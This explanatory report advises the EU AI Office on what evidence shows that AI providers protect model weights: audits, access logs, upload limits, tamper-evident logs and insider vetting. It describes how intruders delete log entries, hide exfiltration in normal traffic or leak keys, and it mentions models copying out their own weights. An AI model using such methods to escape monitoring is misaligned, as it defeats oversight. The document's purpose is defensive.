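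The contract or earlier work for the provider can also compromise a reviewer's independence. A reviewer is not independent if the provider can change its conclusions. If the provider can only stop publication, the reviewer may still be free to reach its own conclusions, although the Code expects reviewers to keep control over publishing their findings. A firm that reviews access controls it designed for the provider is judging its own work, even if the fee is trivial.

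The Code's definition doesn't cover who chooses the reviewer. A provider can approach several independent firms and hire the one with the least demanding methods. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. They discuss paying auditors through insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry-wide levy instead, but recommend none of these because there is little evidence about how well they work. Until something like this exists, the AI Office can ask which other firms the provider considered and why it rejected them.

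### Reviews that exist so far

No full outside review of how a leading developer protects its model weights appears to be public. Brundage and colleagues describe ordinary security audits, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, as mature and widely used, but call the assessment of protections for model weights "far less developed". Providers may have commissioned reviews without disclosing them, and finding out is a good use of an AI Office request.

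The closest public examples of such reviews cover other risks. In 2025 METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at their lowest assurance level. METR also read an unredacted version of a relevant safety document, so it could comment publicly on whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, but OpenAI released that model's weights for anyone to download, so theft of the weights was not a lasting concern.

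The US Commerce Department also has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Testing what a model can do reveals little about who can copy it. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June, then worked with the company to "fortify security" before their return. It is unclear whether this work included protecting the weights. If it did, Anthropic may have records of what the government asked it to change, which would be well worth requesting.

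### The proposed AI Assurance Levels

Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that advocates independent audits of AI companies, and his co-authors come from more than two dozen other institutions. They want outside auditors to check a company's safety and security claims with access to non-public information, and to look at the whole company instead of a single product. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

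| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Model access, some internal documents, key staff | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Extensive documents, samples of logs, staff in several departments | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
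| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Compromised monitoring or hardware supply chains | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware tests, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 immediately achievable and expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but both would require significant investment.

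The cost figures are very rough, but they suggest that price is a weak reason for having no review. A $1 million audit would be about 1.3% of RAND's figure for the cost of training GPT-4.

These levels are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels. An AAL describes how thoroughly the auditors checked, and an SL describes which attackers the protections should stop. An AAL-3 audit could show very convincingly that a provider has reached SL2, while an AAL-1 audit that reports SL4 would rest largely on what the company told the auditors. The AI Office needs both levels to judge how much to rely on an audit's conclusion.

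The higher AALs mainly defend against a company that deceives its auditors. This helps with weight security, because a provider might hide an embarrassing weakness or an unregistered copy. Brundage and colleagues mention that someone could carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, which is such a small action that auditors would struggle to rule it out. But an honest company can also have an intruder it doesn't know about. Even AAL-3 auditors assume that the monitoring works and could miss tampering in the hardware supply chain, and a state could plausibly target either the monitoring or the supply chain.

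### New audits in the United States

Six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the auditor will "monitor model safety". The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish.

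The White House statement describes controls that keep models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An audit of these controls could be good evidence about a model that tries to copy out its own weights, which the Code treats as an insider threat, but it may not cover spies or hackers. The AI Office can check this before the audit is finished, because each company that keeps its promise will have a contract with its auditor by January, and the contract should show whether weight security is in scope. The AI Office could then request the internal standards and any minutes of the board committee.

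An Illinois law will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). California and New York have similar laws but don't require audits.

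Some of the Illinois rules are stricter than the Code's. The auditor must have technical expertise (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and the law requires screening for conflicts of interest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

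However, the auditor mostly checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. The framework has to address cybersecurity, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records, but a company that plans only for attacks by criminals could follow its framework perfectly and get a good audit. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, says the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied". An auditor might reasonably decide that it has, despite nine days without a second approver in an otherwise good year. Those nine days could still matter a great deal to the AI Office, so it should ask for the detailed findings as well as the published result.

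If Meta meets the Illinois law's thresholds, its reports under that law could be especially useful, because Meta doesn't have to write a Model Report. But the AI Office won't have any Illinois reports before 2028, so a review of weight security that a provider already holds is more useful to the Office now.

### Reviewers who know how states attack

Private reviewers can only look for methods they know about. RAND defines an OC5 attacker as having expertise years ahead of public knowledge, so a reviewer who relies on public knowledge can't reproduce such an attacker's methods or say with confidence that they would fail. Reviewers can better assess defenses against OC4 attackers, because security companies investigate state intrusions for their clients and publish many of the details. A good firm therefore knows a lot about how states have broken in, though mostly from operations that someone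 discovered.

The people who know more have often worked for intelligence or defence agencies, and their duty of secrecy usually continues after they leave. For example, a former intelligence officer on a review team may know that a state can tamper with a certain type of storage device during delivery. She might recommend replacing the devices without being able to say why. The provider may then reject an expensive, unexplained recommendation, and the AI Office has no way to judge who was right. If the recommendation itself would reveal the method, she may have to leave it out.

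Reviewers with security clearances, or a government agency, could see the secret material and report only their conclusion. Brundage and colleagues expect that AAL-4 audits may need security clearances and government involvement. METR did something similar on a much smaller scale when it commented on redactions, giving readers an outside opinion on material they couldn't see.

The usefulness of such a conclusion depends largely on how specific it is. "The company's security is appropriate" is almost useless. A cleared team could instead write that it spent four months examining every place the provider keeps weights, assumed an attacker with OC4 resources, found two routes to the weights, and confirmed in a retest that the provider had closed both. The AI Office would then know the scope, the assumed attacker and the result, without the team revealing any secret technique.

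The AI Office would still have to trust the reviewers' reasoning. The US government has faced criticism for keeping its framework for evaluating AI models secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Fortune, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy would be an even bigger problem if the reviewers' conclusion were unfavourable, because the provider couldn't respond properly without knowing the basis for it.

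An agency may also have its own interests. If it uses a software flaw for spying, it might prefer not to mention the flaw in a review. An American agency could be a good judge of how well a provider would resist Chinese intelligence, but it is unlikely to tell the Commission how well the same provider would resist American intelligence. European agencies such as Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI have staff with security clearances and different loyalties. The Commission could try to appoint their experts to carry out its own evaluation, though an American provider might strongly resist showing a foreign government where its weights are.

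Even so, for OC4 attackers, a specific conclusion from a cleared team is probably better evidence than a long report from reviewers who have only public knowledge. The long report is still more useful for ordinary weaknesses, because the AI Office can check its reasoning. The EU and the United States have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007, so in some cases the American government could choose to let cleared EU officials read the classified review itself. The AI Office can ask whether the provider has requested this permission.

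## Reading access logs and inventories of weight copies

A security review describes what the reviewers found at the time. For the rest of the year, the best evidence of who accessed the weights is the provider's logs, which are automatic records from computers, networks and doors. Logs are good evidence that a control worked or failed on particular days, but much weaker evidence that nobody stole the weights, because a capable intruder may bypass logging or delete the logs.

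### The traces a copy leaves

Suppose an engineer copies a model from the main storage cluster to a test server. When she signs in, the system records her account, her device and the time. The storage system records that her account read the weight files. The files are encrypted, so the test server sends a request to unlock them to a key service, a separate system that stores and protects encryption keys, and the service logs the request. Network equipment records how much data moved between the machines. Somebody should then add the test server to the provider's registry of weight copies.

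A thief who walks into the data centre leaves other traces, starting with door badge records. Servers also contain a small management computer that lets staff restart or reinstall them remotely, even when the main system is off. It logs events such as restarts and remote sessions and, on many server models, an opened case or a missing drive. These records matter because someone who starts a server with their own software bypasses the logs of its normal operating system.

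| Record | What an entry typically shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of weight copies | Model version, location, person responsible, date of deletion | Copies that nobody registered |
| Sign-ins | Account, device, time | Who was using the account |
| Storage reads | Account, files, amount of data | Where the data went next |
| Key-service calls | Machine or account, key, time | What the machine did with the decrypted weights |
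| Outbound traffic | Source, destination, amount of data | Usually the content, because it is encrypted |
| Hardware-management events | Restarts, remote sessions, removed drives | Tampering before the server arrived |
| Door badges | Badge, door, time | Who carried the badge and what they took out |

Unlike the other records, the registry depends on someone remembering to update it, unless software does so automatically. The provider should therefore compare it with a search of all its storage. This usually means computing a fingerprint (a short code derived from a file's contents) for every large file and looking for the fingerprints of known weights. This method finds only exact copies. A compressed copy has a different fingerprint, so the search should also list large files that nobody can explain.

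### What the Code requires

Appendix 4.2 of the Code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for alerts when someone copies weights to an "unmanaged" device, meaning one the provider doesn't administer. Under the appendix, providers should encrypt weights with at least 256-bit security during transport and storage, and decrypt them only for legitimate use, into memory that doesn't keep its contents. The appendix also calls for regular inspections of data centres for unauthorised people and devices.

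Under Appendix 4.3, the provider explicitly authorises each person and program that needs access to the weights and checks these authorisations at least every six months. An engineer who changes teams the day after a check could keep her access for nearly six months. The record of each check should show how many authorisations the provider removed. If that number is always zero, the provider either removes access promptly at other times or isn't really doing the checks.

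Appendix 4.5 adds detection tools on all networks and devices, and a security team to follow up on alerts. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors individual computers for suspicious behaviour, while intrusion detection systems mainly monitor network traffic. Engineers may want to leave EDR off training servers because it uses computing power, so the AI Office should ask for a list of machines without it.

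Appendix 4 doesn't explicitly require access logs or say how long to keep them. A provider could have a registry and working alerts but delete its logs every month, which would leave it with little evidence if the AI Office asked whether those controls had worked several months earlier.

### Settings and queries before raw logs

A request for "all access logs" could produce billions of lines and still miss the important ones, because systems record only what they are configured to record. *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL*, written by several government security agencies, warns that default settings don't capture enough detail to distinguish an intruder from an administrator doing ordinary work. Microsoft's incident-response team has found that attacks on the company's key service often leave little evidence if the customer didn't turn on detailed logging at the start.

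The AI Office would therefore learn more by asking for these items, in this order:

1. For every system that stores or unlocks weights, the events it records, the date recording began and the retention period.
2. Any interruptions in logging and any changes to the settings, with the name of the role that approved them.
3. The registry, compared with a search of storage.
4. A table that matches storage reads and decryption calls with approvals, together with the query that produced it.
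5. The raw entries behind every unexplained row, and behind a sample of rows that the AI Office picks.

The query is worth reading because a single line can change the result. For example, engineers often filter out service accounts, which belong to software rather than people, because they generate so many entries. But those accounts may have the broadest access to the weights.

The retention period is the first thing to check because providers delete logs on a schedule. If a provider keeps storage logs for 90 days, its logs from August will be gone by December. The provider should suspend deletion of relevant logs when a request arrives, since it could otherwise delete some of the evidence requested.

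### Employees' names in the logs

Most of these logs identify employees. Where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies, for instance to staff at a provider's European offices, the provider can still comply with a request for the logs, because the GDPR permits processing that EU law requires. But it should send only the personal data needed to answer the request. Logs about American staff at American sites may be outside the GDPR while the provider holds them. Once the Commission has them, it must handle them under a parallel regulation for EU institutions.

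The provider can usually replace names in the logs with codes and keep the key. Each person needs the same code in every system so that the AI Office can check that two different people approved a copy, or that an engineer was in the building when her account signed in at a desk there. The coded logs probably still count as personal data, because the AI Office could ask for a name if an entry needed explaining.

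The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary, which conflicts somewhat with the need to keep logs for a long time for weight security. A provider can justify keeping several years of logs much more easily for the few accounts that can read weights than for every employee's web browsing. New logging may also take time to introduce, for example in Germany, where works councils have a say over systems that can monitor staff.

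### Matching a month of decryption calls

Take an invented provider whose servers call the key service every time they load a certain model. In October, the service logged 12,400 calls. The provider's engineers match them with other records:

| Reason for the call | Calls | Matching record |
|---|---|---|
| Servers starting up to answer customer requests | 11,200 | Deployment log |
| Training and evaluation jobs | 860 | Job approvals |
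| Tests of backups | 240 | Backup schedule |
| Repeat calls after a network fault | 63 | Same machine and job, seconds apart |
| Jobs approved under an old project name | 28 | Approvals that staff found by hand |
| Unexplained | 9 | None |

The nine unexplained calls don't prove that anyone stole the weights. An engineer may have fixed a fault at night without filing a ticket, or an approval may be missing from the database. A call only unlocks the weights, so a thief would also need the files. The next step is to check whether the same machines read the weight files at those times and how much data they sent out afterwards. If those records don't exist either, the provider should report the calls as unexplained.

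One call may be enough to unlock the whole model, so nine calls matter even though they are less than 0.1% of the total.

Even if every call had matched, a thief could still have taken the weights. A server that answers customers' requests holds the decrypted weights in memory, and an intruder on that server could copy them without making another call.

Reversing the comparison is therefore useful, because it can find approved jobs that loaded the model with no logged call to the key service. Suppose there were 14. The servers might have kept the key from an earlier job, which is easy to check. Otherwise, the key service failed to log some calls, or the jobs used an unencrypted copy of the weights. An unencrypted copy could well be a more serious finding than the nine unexplained calls, since anyone who can reach it can use it.

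Detailed approval records make the matching easier. Anthropic said in May 2025 that employees who need access to weights must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission, which expires automatically. With records of these steps, a call made after the permission expired is easy to spot. The emergency account's calls during the nine days in March, in the earlier example, would also be easy to spot because they would have no second approver.

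### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The size of the weights makes some claims about theft possible to check with arithmetic. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. At 10 megabits per second, sending it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days. At 100 kilobits per second it takes about 2.5 years. Smaller copies leave sooner:

| Outbound speed | Full copy, 1 TB | Compressed to half a byte per parameter, 500 GB | Much smaller model derived from it, 50 GB |
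|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 5 days | 11 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 3 months | 6–7 weeks | 5 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 1.3 years | 6–7 weeks |

Suppose the weights are on a network with one outside connection, which a device limits to 100 kbit/s. In six months, at most about 200 GB, a fifth of the model, could have left through it. This holds however skilled the attacker is, even for an OC5 operation, as long as the device worked throughout and nobody could raise the limit. Few other records support such a strong claim about state attackers.

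Traffic records can support a similar claim even if outbound traffic isn't capped. If a storage cluster sent out 300 GB in October, a full copy of a model larger than that didn't leave over the network that month. This holds only if the provider counted every connection, including those to backup sites and other data centres, and the attacker didn't control the equipment that counted the traffic.

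The arithmetic is less helpful for servers that answer customers, because they send out a lot of data. If a service sends 200 GB of text a day, a thief who copied out 4 GB of weights a day would need 250 days to get the full copy but would raise traffic by only 2%, which could easily pass for normal growth. The provider could catch this by comparing the data sent with the amount of text the model produced, which it already counts for billing.

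Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* predicts that the servers running a company's most powerful model will probably send out no more than a few orders of magnitude more data than the model's size over its lifetime. If the total is a thousand times the model's size, a thief who spreads the theft over that lifetime needs only 0.1% of the traffic. To finish within one week of a year-long service, the thief would need about 5% of that week's traffic. An upload limit therefore mostly slows a thief down, and the provider still has to detect the theft.

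Some thefts never appear in traffic records. A 1 TB memory card is about the size of a fingernail, and only hardware events, door records and searches could reveal someone carrying it out. A smaller copy also changes the result greatly, as the table's last column shows. Making a good 50 GB model from a 1 TB one takes a lot of computing power, but an intruder inside a training cluster may have access to it.

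A 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes long, so it can be sent out instantly under any limit on outbound data. If the provider keeps an encrypted backup at a cloud company, a thief could send out the key through the limited connection and take the files from the backup. The limit therefore has to cover encrypted copies too.

In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits on outbound traffic as "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures. It expected to lower the limits until a thief would struggle to extract the weights before being detected. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists limits that make theft of the "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Neither document gives a transfer speed, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Like Anthropic's 2025 policy, the risk report excludes state attackers with new techniques. In May 2026, Anthropic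 was sceptical that fully isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

The AI Office can ask what the speed limit is, where the device that enforces it sits, and which accounts can change it. It should also ask for a list of every exception, because a provider has to move new models from training clusters to the servers that run them, and probably does this at full speed. Anthropic's 2025 report describes reducing exceptions to its controls as ongoing work, so the company very likely has such a list.

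### The stolen Microsoft key

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how hackers stole a signing key from Microsoft, which could not reconstruct the theft because it lacked the logs. The Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, links the hackers, a group called Storm-0558, to the Chinese government. Microsoft used the key to vouch for people signing in to consumer email. With it, the hackers could forge proof of identity, and a flaw in Microsoft's software meant that the forgeries also worked on business and government accounts. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

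The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June 2023, before Microsoft did. It had paid extra for a log that records access to individual mailboxes, and its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access. The alert had given false alarms before and the activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated anyway. Few if any other victims had bought this log. Microsoft switched it on for the Commerce Department after the intrusion, but it recorded only new events.

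Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the hackers had got the key. Its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) said the most probable was that they had used an engineer's account to reach a system crash file from 2021 that contained the key. Microsoft admitted that its retention policies had left it without logs of the theft. In March 2024, it added that it hadn't found any crash file containing the key. When the Board finished its review that month, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. The Board considered this far worse than losing a key in a known way, because Microsoft couldn't tell whether it had fixed the weakness.

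A provider whose weights are stolen could be in a worse position. The State Department could detect the stolen key because the hackers had to use it on systems that others monitored. A thief doesn't need to use stolen weights on the provider's systems, so the logs of the copying may be the only evidence of the theft.

This is a good reason to keep those logs for a long time. The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to their most sensitive keys, analyse the logs continuously, and keep them for as long as a key is in use and at least two years longer. It suggested ten years or more for some especially valuable logs. For access to ordinary customer data, it recommended a default of at least six months. These recommendations don't bind AI providers, but weights are much more like a signing key than ordinary customer data, so a provider that keeps weight-access logs for only six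 months should have to explain why.

### Intruders who use ordinary tools

Long retention also matters because state attackers can stay hidden for years. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its American and allied partners, reports signs that a group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims for at least five years. The agencies attribute the group to the Chinese state.

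Volt Typhoon rarely used malicious software once inside a victim's network. It signed in with stolen administrator accounts and used tools already on the victims' computers, a method known as "living off the land" (LOTL in the joint guidance). In some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours. It also deleted selected log entries. In one case, it exported a list of successful sign-ins, apparently to study how the victim's staff normally worked.

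An intruder like this could leave a provider's sign-in logs looking normal. The joint guidance warns that EDR software may also miss such activity unless the company has adjusted it to its own network.

Unusual access to the weights should be easier to spot than unusual access to email, because few programs have a legitimate reason to read weight files. The AI Office could ask for a list of every account and program that read them in the past year, with the date each first did so. If, for example, a backup tool started reading weights in July but the backup schedule hadn't changed, the Office should ask the provider why.

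Volt Typhoon is strong evidence that state intruders can remain unnoticed, but weaker evidence that they could remove a terabyte of data unnoticed. The agencies concluded that the group wanted to be able to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis, and it was mostly inactive after stealing passwords. Some of its victims were small organisations with limited security. A large AI provider should have better security, though it is also a more attractive target.

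The AI Office can judge a provider's monitoring partly by how the provider learned of past incidents. Microsoft heard about Storm-0558 from a customer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip in April 2026 alerted Anthropic to contractors who were using its models beyond their assigned work. The route they used had been open for several weeks. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Even a fast response can't begin until someone notices the incident, so the AI Office should ask who noticed each one and how long after it began.

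Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, centralised records of its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for threats from people and models. This could make it much easier to find a few suspicious entries among billions, but centralising the records would also give an intruder one obvious place to delete evidence.

### Tamper-evident logs and outside custody

The Australian Cyber Security Centre counts secure storage and the integrity of logs among the four main elements of good logging. In an ordinary log file, an intruder with enough access can delete a line without leaving a gap. A tamper-evident log makes the deletion visible because each new entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it. If someone removes entry 500, the fingerprint in entry 501 doesn't match entry 499, which now precedes it.

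An intruder who controls the whole log system could recalculate every fingerprint from entry 501 onwards. To guard against this, the provider can send the latest fingerprint to an outside organisation, for example once an hour. That organisation stores only a few dozen bytes and learns nothing about the log's contents. If anyone later rewrites an entry made before the last fingerprint was sent, the recalculated fingerprint will no longer match the one the organisation holds.

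A broken chain reveals that someone changed the log, but recovering the missing entry requires a second copy out of the intruder's reach. With outside custody, the provider immediately sends each entry to a separate company or to a system that its own administrators can't alter. This would have been a good defence against the deletions in the Volt Typhoon cases. The entries would show the custodian in detail where the weights are, so the provider should encrypt each entry before sending it.

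Both methods protect only what a system has recorded, whether or not it is true. If an intruder uses a stolen account, the log will name the account's owner instead of the intruder. An intruder who controls the server that produces the entries can make it send false ones or none. Regular test messages from each server help because their absence shows that the server has stopped sending, but a compromised server can keep sending them while withholding all other entries.

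A provider could also deposit fingerprints of its logs with the AI Office. The AI Office probably can't compel this under Article 91, but a provider might volunteer, since the fingerprints don't reveal what the logs contain. If the AI Office later requested the logs, it could check that nobody, including the provider, had edited them since the deposit. It still couldn't tell whether the provider had left anything out before then.

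## Reading insider-risk records

An access log can show that an engineer's account copied the weights, but not that the engineer works for a foreign intelligence service. Companies try to keep such people away from the weights with background checks, training and tests. Records of these measures are weak evidence of protection against a state, because a state can choose people who will pass. Records showing that few people can reach the weights, and that each of them can do little alone, are much stronger evidence.

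### What the Code asks for

Appendix 4.4 of the Code published by the European Commission requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or "might reasonably obtain", read or write access to unreleased weights. The checks must also cover people who can access the systems that manage these permissions, such as an administrator of the approval software who never opens a weight file. Providers must also train staff to recognise and report insider threats. The appendix also includes measures against AI models acting as insiders, such as sandboxes, and checks of training data for tampering. Personnel files don't cover these, so the AI Office has to ask about them separately.

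Appendix 4.3 requires providers to limit the number of people with "non-hardened interface-access" to the weights (roughly, access without safeguards such as a cap on how fast data can come out), but it sets no maximum. The Code also doesn't specify what a background check must include or whether the provider must ever repeat it. A technician at the provider's cloud company may be neither an employee nor a contractor of the provider, and so fall outside the background-check rule.

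Appendix 4.5 adds "periodic personnel integrity testing", which the Code doesn't define. The Code lists the tests as a way to validate protections against insiders, so a staged attempt to get staff to break the rules fits better than a questionnaire about honesty. For example, a tester might pose as a recruiter who offers money for information, or ask an engineer to approve a copy without the usual paperwork. Some employers do use the term for questionnaires, but a dishonest applicant can easily guess the right answers.

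If 35 of 50 engineers report such a request, 10 ignore it and 5 comply, the provider learns how easily an outsider could persuade its staff to break the rules. The provider would still know almost nothing about whether one of the 35 is a spy, because a trained agent would report the request too.

### Which records to request

| Record | What to ask for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount with direct access | The number each month, split into staff, contractors and outside partners | It may leave out administrators who can give themselves access |
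| Vetting | The share of these people the provider has vetted, the date of each latest check, and what it covered | "100% vetted" may mean one check at hiring, years ago |
| Integrity tests | The type of test, and how many people complied, refused or reported it | Staff may have known that a test was coming |
| Leavers' access | The median and the longest time between departure and removal | An average can hide one account that stayed open for weeks |
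| Insider cases | The number opened, what prompted each one, and the outcome | Zero cases may mean that nobody looked |

The monthly headcount is probably the most useful of these. If 40 people had direct access in January, 130 had it in the month before a release, and 125 still had it four months later, the provider gave out access for the release and took almost none of it back. A single figure for the day of the request would not show this. The figures for leavers should also include people who moved to another team, since they stay on the payroll and may never go through a departure checklist.

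Even without names, a small case count can identify someone. If a provider reports one investigation in an office of twelve people, colleagues will know who was investigated. The provider can combine counts from several offices or years, and give more detail only on cases that involved the model weights.

### What EU law allows

A provider can't run the same background checks everywhere. For staff in the EU, Article 10 of the GDPR allows an employer to process data about criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. An applicant's consent alone is not enough. The Code is voluntary, so it can't provide the authorisation. Article 55 of the AI Act is probably too general to do so, since it doesn't mention staff or criminal records.

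Providers therefore depend on national law, which varies. In France, an employer can generally ask to see the short criminal-record extract that people can order for themselves, if the job justifies it, but shouldn't keep a copy. German employers can ask about convictions that are relevant to the job. Checks of identity, qualifications and past employers are easier to justify, and the Code seems to accept them as background checks. A provider could therefore truthfully report that it has vetted everyone, even if its engineers in Paris had a lighter check than those in San Francisco. American checks also have limits. In California, for example, screening firms generally can't report convictions more than seven years old.

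Monitoring staff at work is legal in the EU within limits. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. It found that the national courts had not properly examined whether the company had warned him about the extent of the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method. In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), the same court accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket because the manager had good reason to suspect serious theft and filmed for only ten days. A provider would therefore have a much better case for secretly monitoring one suspect than its whole staff.

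These limits affect weight security less than a provider might suggest, because logs of weight access are easy to justify if staff know about them, and reading private messages would add little. A provider that cites privacy law as its reason for having no records at all should have to name the rule that prohibits them.

### Company vetting and government clearances

A company's background check mostly verifies what the applicant has disclosed. A screening firm confirms degrees and previous jobs, searches court records where the law allows, and perhaps calls a former manager. It has no access to intelligence files and usually can't find out whether someone has met a foreign official.

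A government clearance requires a much deeper investigation. Applicants for a US top-secret clearance must disclose their foreign contacts, travel, past addresses and debts, and knowingly lying is a crime. Investigators interview people who know them and can check government files. Clearance holders must then report foreign travel and certain new contacts, which gives the government a chance to notice changes.

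An AI company can't order government security clearances for its staff. The US government grants them to people who need classified information, almost always US citizens, and many AI researchers are foreign nationals. The SL5 Task Force therefore reasonably doubts whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. Clearance vetting can also fail. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames began spying for the Soviet Union in 1985 and passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991, and the FBI didn't arrest him until 1994.

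### Why most flags are wrong

Spies are rare, so they are hard to find by screening, even with a good test. Suppose a provider has 2,000 staff, two of whom are foreign agents, and its screen flags 80% of agents and 5% of everyone else. On average, it will flag 1.6 agents and about 100 other people, so under 2% of those flagged will be agents.

A person the screen flags is about 16 times as likely to be an agent as a randomly chosen colleague, and the chance for someone it clears falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,700. But the provider can't dismiss 100 people to remove one or two agents, and there is a 36% chance that the screen misses at least one of the two agents.

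The US National Academies published a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector screening for the Department of Energy. They imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and two ways of setting the test:

| Screen | Spies flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider with 2,000 staff and 2 agents | 1.6 on average | About 100 | 1.6% |
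| Polygraph set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph set to avoid false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the stricter threshold, far fewer innocent people fail the test, but far fewer spies fail it too. The National Academies concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. A 1988 law forbids most private employers in the United States from using it for this purpose.

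A second, independent check helps a lot. If investigators look into everyone the first screen flagged, and also catch 80% of agents and wrongly suspect 5% of others, about 6 people remain under suspicion, about 1 in 5 of them an agent. But independence is hard to achieve, because an agent whose cover story survives a records check may well have one that survives an interview.

The 80% figure is also very generous for an ordinary background check. An intelligence service that wants someone inside an AI company will prefer a candidate with a real degree and no criminal record. If the check flags agents no more often than it flags other people, it provides no information about who is an agent, however many people it covers.

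The AI Office therefore can't infer from the number of flagged employees whether a provider has been infiltrated. It can learn more from what the provider did about the flags. If the provider closed a hundred flags in one afternoon, its review was probably a formality. The provider also needs to treat flagged people fairly, since nearly all of them are innocent. A screen that flags everyone with relatives in a particular country would be hard to defend under EU discrimination law, and could drive away the employees most likely to notice a recruitment attempt from that country.

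### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding began working at Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to trial evidence described in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account. The pages covered Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates them. The charges did not involve model weights. According to the Justice Department, the indictment dates the first upload to 21 May 2022 and the last to 2 May 2023. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) reports that he first copied the material into a note-taking app on his work laptop.

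Google found out only after he resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024), it learned that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese company at an investor conference in Beijing. Google then searched his network history and found the uploads. The records went back 19 months, but apparently nobody had checked them for this pattern.

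Vetting records would have been little help. Ding began copying files three years after Google hired him, so there was nothing for the original background check to find, and a repeat check of criminal records in 2022 would very probably have been clean. He did not tell Google about either of his two Chinese companies, so a yearly form about outside jobs would have helped only if someone had verified it. Removing his access quickly when he resigned would also have been too late, because he had already downloaded the files to his own computer.

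The door records were also wrong, because a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his request on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, while Ding was in China. Comparing the badge records with travel or sign-in data might have revealed this on 4 December, but that was seven months after the last upload.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the government is appealing the dismissal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing too, according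 to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

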